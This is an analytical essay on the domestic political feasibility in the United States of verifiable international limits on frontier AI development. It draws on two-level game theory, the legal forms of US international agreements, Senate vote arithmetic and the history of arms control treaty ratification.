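# Domestic political feasibility of verifiable limits on frontier AI development

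## What is being limited, and who has to agree?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, with those in the United States leading and Chinese developers next. People who fear what these systems may do have proposed that governments limit their development. Many of the proposals call for an agreement between rivals, since neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to hold back alone. Such an agreement can still fail at home, because a government that has settled terms abroad has to get them past its own legislature, its voters and the companies that build the systems. Domestic political feasibility means whether the government could do this.

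Proposals differ in what they would limit. One is a cap on training compute, which would bar anyone from training a system with more than an agreed amount of compute (the computing power, in chips and running time, that developers use to train or run a system). Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses such a cap as his working case and points out that it slows progress without stopping it, because better training data and algorithms would keep improving the systems that developers can still build.

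Under a temporary pause, which is stricter but shorter, developers stop training more capable systems until a set date, when the governments meet and decide whether to extend it. Finke sees a weakness in this approach because developers who expect the pause to lapse will spend it preparing to speed ahead afterward. A third approach requires a government's approval before a company releases a finished system, but doesn't restrict training or the company's internal use of the system. Some people want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. This ban applies to a level of ability, regardless of the amount of computing behind it, and its strictest version has no end date. The term can cause confusion in American politics because the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general since September 2026.

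A state that keeps to a limit while its rival cheats may fall behind in a technology with military uses, and may learn of the cheating too late to catch up. Each side will therefore want verification, a way to check that the other is complying, before it accepts a limit.

### Two tables

The standard account of how domestic politics affects international bargaining is the theory of "two-level games". Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, compared a national leader to someone playing on two boards at once, with foreign counterparts at one and legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers at the other. A concession that makes good sense on the foreign board can lose the leader their job at home. Putnam called the bargaining between governments Level I, and the argument inside each country about whether to accept the result Level II.

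Putnam also uses "ratification" more broadly than lawyers do. In law, it is a state's formal act of binding itself to a treaty. For Putnam, it covers any domestic decision that an agreement needs before it can take effect, whether or not anyone votes. Those who decide may be senators, civil servants, or a trade union that can wreck an austerity programme by refusing to cooperate. The process need not be democratic. In 1930, for example, Japan's armed forces had a special say over the London Naval Treaty. The broader definition suits frontier AI because private companies own the chips and employ the engineers, so they could do a good deal to help or frustrate a limit without casting a vote.

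Putnam's central idea is the win-set, the set of all possible agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. The vote must be yes or no because both countries have to accept the identical text, so any amendment reopens the negotiation. Approvers therefore choose between the negotiated deal and no deal, even if they would prefer a different deal. An agreement is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands War of 1982, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative settlements, but domestic politics in one country or the other blocked each of them. Putnam writes that war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the win-sets did not overlap.

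Suppose that American and Chinese negotiators have agreed on everything about a compute cap except inspections, and that inspections can be rated for intrusiveness from 0 (none) to 10 (foreign inspectors in any data centre at any hour). China's leaders will accept anything up to 5. In Washington, approval depends on the pivotal senator, whose vote completes the required majority. If that senator demands at least 4, any deal between 4 and 5 can pass in both capitals. If the senator demands at least 6, no deal can pass in both, regardless of the diplomats' skill or the presidents' relationship.

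Which senator is pivotal depends on how large the majority must be. Line up all hundred from the least demanding to the most. Where 60 votes suffice, the sixtieth senator in the line decides. Where the rule is 67, the sixty-seventh decides, and that senator asks for at least as much and probably more. If the sixtieth demands 4 and the sixty-seventh demands 6, the same agreement passes under one rule and dies under the other. (The example flatters inspections in one respect. They would presumably run both ways, and a senator who wants Chinese data centres open to Americans may balk at Chinese inspectors in American ones. For that senator a higher number can be worse.)

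A narrow win-set gives a negotiator some leverage. If the pivotal senator insists on 5, the American negotiator can truthfully say that nothing less will pass, and China, which would accept 5, has a reason to concede it. The Carter administration used this tactic with Panama, warning several times that a new canal treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. But a narrower win-set also raises the risk that talks collapse, or that a leader signs a deal and cannot deliver it. Putnam calls the second outcome involuntary defection, in which the government meant to keep its promise but those who had to approve it refused. Even a Chinese leader who completely trusts an American president therefore has to consider whether the Senate will approve the deal. Involuntary defection differs from cheating, but the other country can find it hard to tell which has happened.

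In Putnam's theory, international negotiation can also make a policy easier to adopt at home. He built the theory around the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised to try for 7 percent growth, and Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy but had been losing the argument at home. Foreign pressure helped these minorities prevail, and the governments carried out nearly everything they had pledged. Putnam argued that neither the pressure nor the minority would have been enough alone. This suggests that a foreign offer to limit AI development would most help a president who already had allies at home in favour of limits, and would do very little for one who had none.

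Economists later argued about whether the Bonn package was wise, while Putnam asked how it had become politically possible. Whether a limit on AI is politically feasible is likewise separate from whether it is wise, so a forecast that the Senate would approve one is no reason to think that it should.

### The American routes

Saying that "the Senate" has to agree is a simplification, because an American president can make an international commitment in several legal forms. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) describes them in a report for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress on law and policy. The table adds a purely domestic option, a statute.

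| Route | What it is | Approval it takes | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A binding agreement that the president makes with the Senate's "advice and consent" | Two-thirds of the senators present | In practice, the president |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A binding agreement that Congress authorises by ordinary legislation | A majority in each house, usually after 60 senators agree to end debate, and the president's signature | Congress by a later law; also the president, unless the authorising law restricts it (some scholars dispute this) |
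| Sole executive agreement | A binding agreement that rests on the president's own constitutional powers | The president's alone | The president |
| Political commitment | An undertaking between governments with no legal force | The president's alone | The president |
| Domestic statute | A law that limits AI developers at home, with no foreign partner | The same as other legislation, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Congress and the president by a later law, or Congress over a veto |

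Commentators whom Mulligan cites estimate that more than 90 percent of American international agreements have been executive agreements of some kind rather than treaties. The president can also make an executive agreement under a treaty the Senate has already approved, if that treaty allows it, but no treaty on frontier AI exists. The North American Free Trade Agreement was a congressional-executive agreement, so this form can be used for large and bitterly contested deals.

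Scholars disagree about whether a congressional-executive agreement can be used for arms control, as Mulligan reports. No court has held that executive agreements can replace treaties on every subject, or specified which subjects require the Senate's consent to a treaty. The law professor John Yoo argued in 2001 that agreements on matters outside Congress's listed powers, including arms control, must be treaties. Others, including Bruce Ackerman and David Golove, hold that a congressional-executive agreement is a complete substitute. Practice tends to support their view. In 1972 Congress approved the interim agreement with the Soviet Union on offensive missiles, part of SALT I, by a joint resolution of both houses.

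A sole executive agreement, which the president makes without Congress, is the easiest kind of agreement to make but the weakest once made. Courts have held that it gives way to a conflicting federal statute when the subject is within Congress's authority, as the regulation of commerce is. If Congress openly opposes the agreement and the president's power over the subject is doubtful, it is unclear whether a court would give the agreement any effect.

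A political commitment avoids these difficulties because it creates no legal duties, and the United States has already used one for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists a multilateral Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy among recent examples, along with a June 2026 memorandum with Iran. The State Department relied on the president's constitutional authority alone for every non-binding instrument in its public reports through July 2026. A 2022 law requires the Secretary of State to send Congress, each month, the text of any non-binding instrument likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, but it exempts instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. That exemption could conceivably cover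 an understanding with China about military AI.

Many treaty provisions are not self-executing. They bind the United States towards other countries, but American courts will not enforce them until Congress passes a law to put them into effect. That law must pass both houses, even though two-thirds of the Senate has already approved the treaty. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, for example, and Congress passed the implementing act in 1998. A treaty on frontier AI would aim at the conduct of private companies, so it would very probably need such a law too. Its supporters would then need 67 senators for the treaty and ordinary majorities in both houses for the statute that lets the government enforce it against a developer. A congressional-executive agreement can combine approval and implementation in one bill.

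### Section 33

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 narrows the president's choice. Lawyers still call the relevant provision section 33, though it is now section 303 (22 U.S.C. § 2573). It bars any action under any act of Congress that would oblige the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress authorises the step by new legislation. Congress added the threshold of military significance in 1994. The 1961 text, on its face, covered reductions of any size.

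If section 33 applies to a limit on AI, the president cannot make a binding deal by signature alone (or at least such a deal would be open to serious challenge), which leaves a treaty or a vote of both houses. Much therefore depends on whether frontier AI counts as "armaments", which the act does not settle. Its definition of arms control in the U.S. Code covers "armaments of all kinds" without defining an armament.

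A lawyer for the president could argue, though the argument is weaker than it looks, that another section of the act treats "technology with potential military application" as separate from armaments. The section lists the programmes about which agencies must supply information. Two clauses cover nuclear armaments and other armaments, and a third covers programmes involving such technology, which Congress might not have listed separately if it already considered the technology to be armaments. But the third clause is a catch-all for "any other program" and also names weapons systems, which are clearly armaments, so inclusion in that clause does not show that something falls outside the term.

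The president's lawyer has a better argument about ownership. Section 33 protects the armaments "of the United States", and a frontier model belongs to the company that trained it. But the armed forces may come to depend on these models, and a cap that held down the systems available to the Pentagon would look very much like a limit on American arms. The answer may well depend on the type of limit. A compute cap that applied to both military and civilian developers seems rather close to an arms limit, and so does a ban on superintelligence if generals regard it as a decisive weapon. A rule that companies must get approval before they release a product to the public seems far from one.

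In any case, the wording leaves a president two ways around section 33. The provision covers steps that would "obligate" the United States, and a political commitment is not legally binding. It also concerns action under an act of Congress, so a president relying only on constitutional powers could argue that it does not apply. Neither route would produce an agreement with much legal force, but section 33 cannot prevent a president and a foreign leader from jointly announcing that their countries intend to limit frontier AI development.

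### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats gained nine Senate seats in the November 2026 midterms and will hold 56 of the 100, Scripps News reported on 1 December, the day they chose Chuck Schumer as majority leader. The 56 include Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them. Democrats will also control the House, and Donald Trump remains president until January 2029.

In the most favorable case for an AI limit, all 100 senators vote and every Democrat votes yes. A treaty needs a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes, so 11 Republicans, a quarter of their number, would have to support it. Legislation needs 60 votes to end a filibuster, in which a minority blocks a final vote by refusing to close debate, so it would need 4 Republicans. Each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed in each case by one.

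Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so absences can lower the number required. If ten Republicans stay away, the treaty needs 60 of the remaining 90 votes, and 4 Republican votes are enough. A senator who is afraid to vote for a treaty can therefore still help it pass by missing the vote. Further absences would not reduce the number of votes needed below 60, because opponents can filibuster a treaty too, and ending debate takes 60 votes regardless of how many senators are present.

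In win-set terms, the pivotal senator for a treaty is the eleventh most willing Republican, and for a congressional-executive agreement the fourth. These two senators could easily have quite different demands about inspections. Needing only the fourth is the main practical attraction of the legislative route in the new Congress, and the House adds no obstacle as long as Democrats there vote together.

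The gap between the votes needed for a bill and for a treaty could widen, because the Senate can change its filibuster rule, while the two-thirds requirement for treaties is in the Constitution. Chris Van Hollen, who lost the race for majority leader to Schumer by 38 votes to 12, had raised the idea of changing the rules so that Democrats could pass their priorities more easily, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*. Without a filibuster, 56 Democrats could pass an AI bill with no Republican votes, but a treaty would still need 11 Republicans.

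All this assumes a president who wants the limit, or at least tolerates it. A president who opposes it can block an international agreement however many members of Congress support it, because only the president negotiates with foreign governments, and a treaty approved by the Senate takes effect only if the president ratifies it. Congress has more power to end agreements than to make them. In 1986, it overrode Ronald Reagan's veto of a sanctions law that, among other things, instructed the Secretary of State to end an air services agreement with South Africa.

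Congress can limit American companies by statute against a president's wishes if two-thirds of each house votes to override his veto. In the Senate, that would again require 11 Republicans. In the House, it would require 290 votes if all 435 members took part. The final House count was still open at the end of November, but The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026), produced by an automated newsroom, put the Democrats at 259 or more, so they would need at most 31 Republicans. The same article reports that Trump promised before the election to "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, but said on 20 November that he might work with Democrats on healthcare. A statute passed over his veto would bind American developers and nobody in China, so its supporters would face the objection that the United States was restricting only itself.

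### How long each route lasts

A rival will care how easily the next president can abandon an agreement, and the best-known warning is the Iran nuclear deal. In July 2015, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed with the United States and other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. Barack Obama did not send the deal to the Senate as a treaty. Both his administration and Trump's regarded it as a political commitment, an unsigned document of "voluntary measures", as the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* describes it. The UN Security Council's endorsement may have turned some of the commitments into legal obligations, according to The Iran Primer's *Legality of Withdrawing from Nuclear Deal*, but this remained in dispute. Trump withdrew in May 2018, less than three years after the deal was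 reached, without asking Congress.

*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) partly attributes the collapse of the Iran nuclear deal to the form Obama chose for it. The paper suggests the deal might have held if he had submitted it as a treaty or arranged in advance for Congress to approve it. But he almost certainly lacked the votes. A treaty would have needed 67 senators in favour, and in September 2015, 58 voted to advance a resolution rejecting the deal. Obama's only realistic choice may have been between a fragile agreement and no agreement. One of the two main US political parties never accepted the bargain, which could explain both the choice of form and the collapse.

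Treaties have a better record, although in practice they don't stop a president from withdrawing. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, lasted until George W. Bush withdrew in 2002. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, lasted until Trump withdrew in 2019. Entering a treaty takes the votes of 67 senators, but neither president sought the Senate's consent to leave. The Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to end them, as Mulligan notes. When senators sued Jimmy Carter for terminating a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who has the power to end a treaty.

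The difference between three decades and three years is still striking. Some of it must come from selection, because an agreement that can win 67 senators already has supporters in both parties, and a new president of either party inherits some of them. It is hard to tell from three cases how much the treaty form adds beyond that, and the Cold War treaties also covered weapons that changed slowly.

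A congressional-executive agreement has less prestige than a treaty but may bind later presidents more firmly. In 2018 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that Trump could withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement on his own, because presidents may leave a congressional-executive agreement unless the law that authorised it restricts withdrawal. Some scholars thought this gave the president too much power, but even on the department's own view, Congress could write such a restriction into the authorising act. When Congress authorised the United States to join the World Health Organization, it reserved the right to withdraw but required one year's notice. Congress has also tried to restrict withdrawal from a treaty, through a defence law of December 2023 that bars the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of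 Congress.

Making withdrawal difficult would also reduce initial support for an agreement, because governments are slower to join agreements they cannot leave. Finke expects this to matter a lot for AI, where a government's view of the risks and benefits may change faster than in other fields. The ABM Treaty and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty both let a party withdraw if it declares that "extraordinary events" have forced it to, and Finke would give an AI agreement a similar clause with four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that saw an outsider start building one could leave in time to stay ahead. This notice period is short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier survey. It might make an agreement easier for a nervous senator to accept, but a Chinese negotiator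 would see how soon the United States could leave.

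## Why did the US Senate approve some arms control treaties and not others?

To approve an agreement with China to limit frontier AI, senators would have to accept a restraint on American power in return for one on a rival. The Senate has done this many times for nuclear and chemical weapons. The table lists the main cases since 1963, with the president at the time of the vote and the party that held the Senate.

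| Treaty | What it limited | President | Senate majority | Signed | Vote | For–against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Kennedy (D) | D | Aug 1963 | Sep 1963 | 80–19 |
| ABM | Defences against nuclear missiles | Nixon (R) | D | May 1972 | Aug 1972 | 88–2 |
| SALT II | Long-range missiles and bombers | Carter (D) | D | Jun 1979 | None | None |
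| INF | Land-based missiles of intermediate range | Reagan (R) | D | Dec 1987 | May 1988 | 93–5 |
| START I | Long-range nuclear forces | G. H. W. Bush (R) | D | Jul 1991 | Oct 1992 | 93–6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | All chemical weapons | Clinton (D); Bush signed it | R | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | 74–26 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | All nuclear explosions | Clinton (D) | R | Sep 1996 | Oct 1999 | 48–51 |
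| Moscow Treaty | Long-range nuclear warheads | G. W. Bush (R) | R | May 2002 | Mar 2003 | 95–0 |
| New START | Long-range nuclear forces | Obama (D) | D | Apr 2010 | Dec 2010 | 71–26 |

(The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) gives the ABM vote as 83–17, which repeats its figure for a treaty about the seabed and looks like a slip. The Senate's tally was 88–2.)

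Of the treaties in the table that came to a vote, those under Republican presidents drew at most six votes against, and those under Democrats drew at least 19. Senators may trust Republican presidents more on defence, or Democratic presidents may have taken on harder treaties. The vote totals don't show which explanation is right, and some treaties outside the table don't fit the pattern. The Senate approved START II, a further cut in long-range forces, by 87–4 under Clinton in 1996, while 15 senators voted against the Non-Proliferation Treaty under Nixon in 1969.

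### Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs

John F. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests. According to *Politics over Promise* (Miller, 1984), a study of the domestic obstacles to arms control, he settled for less because he could not win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, and did not believe the Senate would approve a treaty they opposed. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect an explosion from a distance, but underground tests remained legal.

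The Chiefs told senators they could support the treaty if the government adopted four safeguards. It would have to keep up a vigorous programme of underground tests, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and get better at detecting Soviet violations. Kennedy agreed to all four in a letter to the Senate's Democratic and Republican leaders. The Senate approved the treaty seven weeks after the signing.

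The safeguards were a side payment, something a government gives a legislator or institution in return for support. They also worked against part of the treaty's purpose. Supporters had hoped a test ban would slow the development of new warheads, but the president had now promised to keep up intensive underground testing. Twenty years later, Miller judged that the treaty had protected the environment but had done little to constrain the superpowers' nuclear programmes.

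Later administrations made similar concessions to win support for treaties. In 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the SALT I agreements, which included the ABM Treaty, on the fairly explicit condition that the administration back a broad programme of new strategic weapons. In 1990 the Senate considered the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which caps underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. According to the Congressional Research Service study, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee proposed a declaration in favour of five safeguards that the Joint Chiefs had originally put forward.

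### SALT II

Jimmy Carter also secured the Chiefs' support for his treaty, SALT II, but the treaty still failed. It would have capped each side's long-range missiles and bombers, and it took three presidents seven years to negotiate. Gerald Ford had nearly finished it in 1976 but put it on hold while Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination. Carter lost more time in March 1977 by making an ambitious proposal that departed from what the Soviets had already discussed. He later wrote that the treaty had required as much negotiation in the United States as with the Soviet Union.

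SALT II was in trouble by the time President Carter signed it in June 1979. In the Iranian revolution, the United States had lost listening posts that it used to follow Soviet missile tests, so even some Democrats doubted that the country could verify the treaty's limits. Critics also complained that Soviet forces were still growing. The Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against the treaty, had published a poll that March. Among respondents with an opinion, 71 percent either opposed the treaty or wanted more protection for American interests before they would support it. Among all respondents, 20 percent supported it. An opponent's poll warrants a little suspicion, and the 71 percent combines people who wanted a better treaty with people who wanted none. But Miller reports that even sympathetic senators were glad to avoid a vote.

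Soviet conduct then made approval, already difficult, even less likely. In late August Frank Church, the Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, announced that the Soviet Union had a combat brigade in Cuba. Church faced a difficult re-election in Idaho, and Miller thinks this explains his behaviour. His committee nevertheless sent the treaty to the full Senate in November, with 2 reservations and 18 statements and understandings. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to postpone considering the treaty. No later president asked the Senate to resume.

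Miller blames the failure of SALT II on the dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements*, a brief for Congress, Woolf (2015) judges that the treaty probably lacked the votes anyway. If Woolf is right, the invasion explains when Carter gave up on the treaty better than it explains why the treaty failed, and it may have spared him a defeat in the Senate.

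The United States kept to SALT II's limits after the treaty had lost its chance of Senate approval. Reagan had opposed the treaty, but as president he pledged not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. According to Woolf, that policy lasted until 1985, when the treaty would have expired.

### The one defeat

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibited all nuclear explosions, which Kennedy had also wanted to do. Bill Clinton signed it in September 1996 and submitted it to the Senate a year later. In January 1998, Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, told Clinton that the treaty was "very low on the Committee's list of priorities". Helms said he would take it up only after the Senate had voted on the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and on amendments to the ABM Treaty. For most of the next two years, the committee held no hearings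 devoted to the test ban.

In September 1999 Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota, threatened to stay on the Senate floor and object to routine business until the treaty got a vote. Two Republicans, Jon Kyl and Paul Coverdell, had been arranging briefings for their colleagues on the case against it. By 30 September they had lined up 42 votes against the treaty, more than the 34 needed to block it. That day Trent Lott, the majority leader, offered the Democrats the vote they wanted, after ten hours of debate starting the next week. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, objected that this was too fast and that Lott was assuming defeat. The two parties then agreed on a timetable that allowed only slightly more time.

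Senate committees squeezed their hearings on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty into the week before the debate. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Henry Shelton, backed the treaty, while the directors of the weapons laboratories were more cautious about whether old warheads could be kept reliable without tests. Senators argued about that and about whether other countries could hide militarily useful explosions. By then most people expected the treaty to be defeated. Sixty-two senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter asking their leaders to defer the vote, as did President Clinton in a separate request. But postponing it required unanimous consent, and some senators objected.

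On 13 October the treaty got 48 votes, 19 short of the 67 it needed. Only four Republicans voted for it, so most of the Republicans who had signed the letter preferred a delay to the treaty itself. Robert Byrd, a Democrat, voted "present" for the first time in 41 years to protest how little most senators understood of the details. A longer debate might have changed some minds, but supporters would have had to win over at least nine of the 42 opponents whom Kyl and Coverdell had already found.

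Public support was not enough to get the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty through the Senate, which rejected it in 1999. Bower (2008), in *An Invitation to Struggle*, compares it with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate had approved two years earlier under the same president and with the same party in control. He describes public support for both as overwhelming, so it can't explain why only one passed. He argues that senators can vote against a popular arms control treaty without much fear of punishment, because the subject is technical and few voters follow it closely. In his view, a treaty needs a coalition from both parties and a president who leads it throughout. But he also says that Clinton neglected this work for much of the time when the two treaties were pending, so the difference between them remains partly unexplained.

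### What the successes shared

The Joint Chiefs endorsed all nine treaties in the table, including the two that failed, so their endorsement doesn't explain why some passed and others didn't. It may still be necessary, but no president has tested this by sending the Senate a major arms treaty that the Chiefs opposed. Miller explains that the Chiefs rarely oppose a treaty because they win their concessions earlier, while the government is still deciding what to propose. Their influence is easier to see in what presidents leave out. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger did not pursue a ban on missiles with multiple warheads in SALT I, partly because Laird and the Chiefs strongly opposed it, though Kissinger blamed the Soviets. If the Pentagon came to rely on frontier AI, it could presumably weaken a proposed limit in the same way, long before a treaty reached the Senate.

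Preparation across party lines seems to have mattered more. In 1985 the Senate set up an Arms Control Observer Group with members from both parties, who attended the talks with the Soviet Union and met officials frequently. The Senate later approved the INF Treaty and START I with a combined 11 votes against. The group became less active in the 1990s, and in 1999 the senators who had prepared most thoroughly were those who opposed the test ban. It's hard to know how much the observers contributed to the earlier approvals, because the Soviet Union was also changing under Mikhail Gorbachev and no longer existed when the Senate voted on START I.

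Hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union did not always prevent the Senate from approving arms control treaties. It approved the Limited Test Ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the ABM Treaty while the Soviet Union was arming the forces Americans were fighting in Vietnam. Miller suggests that Americans feared both nuclear war and the Soviet Union, and that their view of arms control depended on which they feared more at the time. The missile crisis probably made war seem the greater danger, whereas the invasion of Afghanistan drew attention to the Soviets. People who worry about both advanced AI and China may be similarly divided, in which case the effect of a crisis on support for a limit would depend on which of the two it made more frightening.

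The Senate approved the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and START I in presidential election years, START I with barely a month to go before the vote. Timing therefore matters less predictably than Miller thought. He estimated that as many as two years in every four could be bad for arms control, because a new administration spends about a year reviewing policy and an election year brings partisan attacks. Republican presidents submitted all three treaties, so perhaps elections are mainly a problem for Democrats. Under Democratic presidents, SALT II was still pending when an election year began, and in September 1996 supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention, unsure they had enough votes, postponed it until after the election.

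### Conditions

The Senate can also approve a treaty with conditions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) distinguishes several kinds. An amendment changes the treaty's text, so the other country must agree to it, and the Senate rarely adopts one. A reservation changes a party's obligations, and in a bilateral treaty it also needs the other side's agreement. An understanding interprets the treaty without altering it, and a declaration states a policy or position. Some conditions bind only the American president. Robert Dole said that one he attached to the INF Treaty required something of the president but nothing more of the Soviets.

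Conditions therefore give senators more options than the yes-or-no choice in Putnam's theory. Senators who dislike a deal can win domestic concessions in exchange for their votes without reopening international negotiations. Before the mid-1980s, the Senate approved most arms control treaties without formal conditions, but it has since attached significant ones to the major treaties. One of the first arose from a dispute over the ABM Treaty, which the Reagan administration had reinterpreted to allow work on space-based defences. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it required the government to interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it at the time. Any different interpretation would need the Senate's consent or a new law.

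The Senate can attach a condition to a treaty by majority vote, although approving the treaty takes two-thirds, and this gives a hostile majority some leverage. In 1997 the Senate unanimously approved a change to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, but only after Republicans had added an unrelated condition. It required Clinton to promise, before completing ratification, that he would submit a separate agreement on which countries had inherited the Soviet Union's place in the ABM Treaty. Some senators wanted to defeat that agreement in order to undermine the ABM Treaty. Democrats objected to the condition but did not have the votes to remove it.

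### How much can the record prove?

Woolf counts around 20 arms control agreements over sixty years that affected American weapons or military activities. The Senate voted down one of them. Three other times, it did not vote on a treaty it would probably have rejected: the Threshold Test Ban, SALT II and, in 1996, the Chemical Weapons Convention. Counting only the votes therefore overstates the Senate's support for arms control treaties.

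But several people can stop a treaty before it reaches a vote. Presidents give up terms they don't expect to get past the Senate, as Kennedy did. They may also never submit a treaty, or decline to try again with one that has failed. Barack Obama promised to pursue ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban but never asked the Senate for another vote. The Foreign Relations Committee usually holds back a treaty it expects the Senate to reject, and the treaty then stays on the committee's calendar indefinitely. The treaties that come to a vote are therefore mostly ones that somebody already expected to pass. Because of this selection bias, their success rate is weak evidence of how the Senate would treat a limit on AI picked for its merits.

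The 1999 defeat was not typical either. It happened because Democrats had demanded a vote and the Republicans who controlled the timetable knew they would win. If Lott had been less sure of the result, he might have left the treaty in Helms's committee, and this list would include no outright rejections.

There are also too few cases to separate the effects of each explanation. In 1979 SALT II faced doubts about verification, provocative Soviet conduct, organised opposition and an approaching election all at once, so we cannot tell how much each one mattered. The cases do suggest that much of the persuading happens before the formal debate. Kennedy had made his bargain with the Joint Chiefs by the time the Senate voted on the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, and Republicans had more than enough votes to block the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty before the debate on it opened in 1999.

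Miller went further, arguing in 1984 that any agreement able to survive so many domestic obstacles must be modest. At that point the Senate had not approved a major arms treaty for more than a decade. In 1988 it approved the INF Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, and it later approved START I, which reduced long-range forces. Miller's rule was too strong, although both treaties depended on a change of leadership in Moscow.

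### Were the senators right to resist?

Some critics of arms control think the obstacles are useful. They argue that the United States should not limit its forces in exchange for a promise that others might do the same, and that without strict enforcement it will comply while its rivals cheat. They can point to American accusations that Russia violated the INF Treaty and the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. Miller, who wanted more arms control, accepts that the obstacles protect the country from bad agreements.

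The Threshold Test Ban is the strongest example in the sceptics' favour. In the 1970s many senators doubted that seismic instruments could measure the size of Soviet tests. They asked for a better agreement, and the Senate held off. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed new protocols on verification. According to Woolf, most analysts agree that these gave the United States greater confidence that it could check compliance.

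It took nearly 15 years, however, and both countries had pledged to observe the 150-kiloton limit in the meantime, so the United States lived under the limit without the better monitoring. Woolf also finds that this was the only one of the four troubled treaties that negotiators later changed to meet the Senate's concerns. The record gives senators little reason to expect that rejecting a treaty will lead to a stronger one. Miller also points out that obstacles that stop bad agreements stop good ones too.

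The Moscow Treaty poses a different problem for the view that senators screen out weak agreements. It had no verification provisions and did not define the weapons to be reduced, yet no senator voted against it. A plausible explanation is that it required very little of the United States. George W. Bush had meant to cut American forces without a treaty and agreed to put the cuts in writing only because Russia insisted, so even if Russia cheated, the United States would give up nothing it hadn't already planned to. If so, senators were judging how much a treaty would constrain their own country at least as much as how well it was drafted. They would probably examine a cap on frontier AI that slowed American companies much more closely than they examined the Moscow Treaty.

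### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia stopped taking part in its verification. The two countries also had no legally binding limits on their long-range offensive weapons between 1977, when part of SALT I expired, and December 1994, when START I took effect. For some of that time, though, both sides informally observed SALT II, and the ABM Treaty still restricted their missile defences.

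The remaining agreements between the United States and Russia are older and narrower. The Limited Test Ban and the 150-kiloton cap on underground tests still apply to both countries, as do the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the treaties that ban nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed. Both countries belong to the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, although the State Department has raised concerns about Russia's compliance. They have had a hotline since 1963, and a 1988 agreement requires each to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range missile. None of these agreements limits how many nuclear warheads either country may deploy.

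## Does it take a hawk to win approval for limits?

In foreign policy, a hawk is a leader known for distrusting a rival state and preferring strength to concessions, while a dove is known for favouring cooperation. Americans often say that "only Nixon could go to China", because Richard Nixon had made his name as an anti-communist before he visited Beijing in 1972, and few people could call him soft on communism. If the saying holds for arms control, it may help explain why treaties met so little opposition in the Senate under Republican presidents. It would also mean that a limit on frontier AI is most likely to win approval under a president who seems unlikely to want one.

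Cukierman and Tommasi's *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998) gave the saying a formal basis. In their model, leaders know more than voters about the state of the world, and voters are unsure of their leaders' ideology. When a leader proposes peace with a rival, voters cannot be sure whether conditions favour peace or the leader wanted it regardless. The second explanation is hard to believe of a hawk, so voters learn more about conditions from a hawk's proposal. Under some circumstances, a governing party improves its electoral prospects by proposing a policy that is out of character.

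The argument applies only when the disagreement is about facts. Someone who opposes any deal with China on principle will learn nothing useful from a hawk proposing one.

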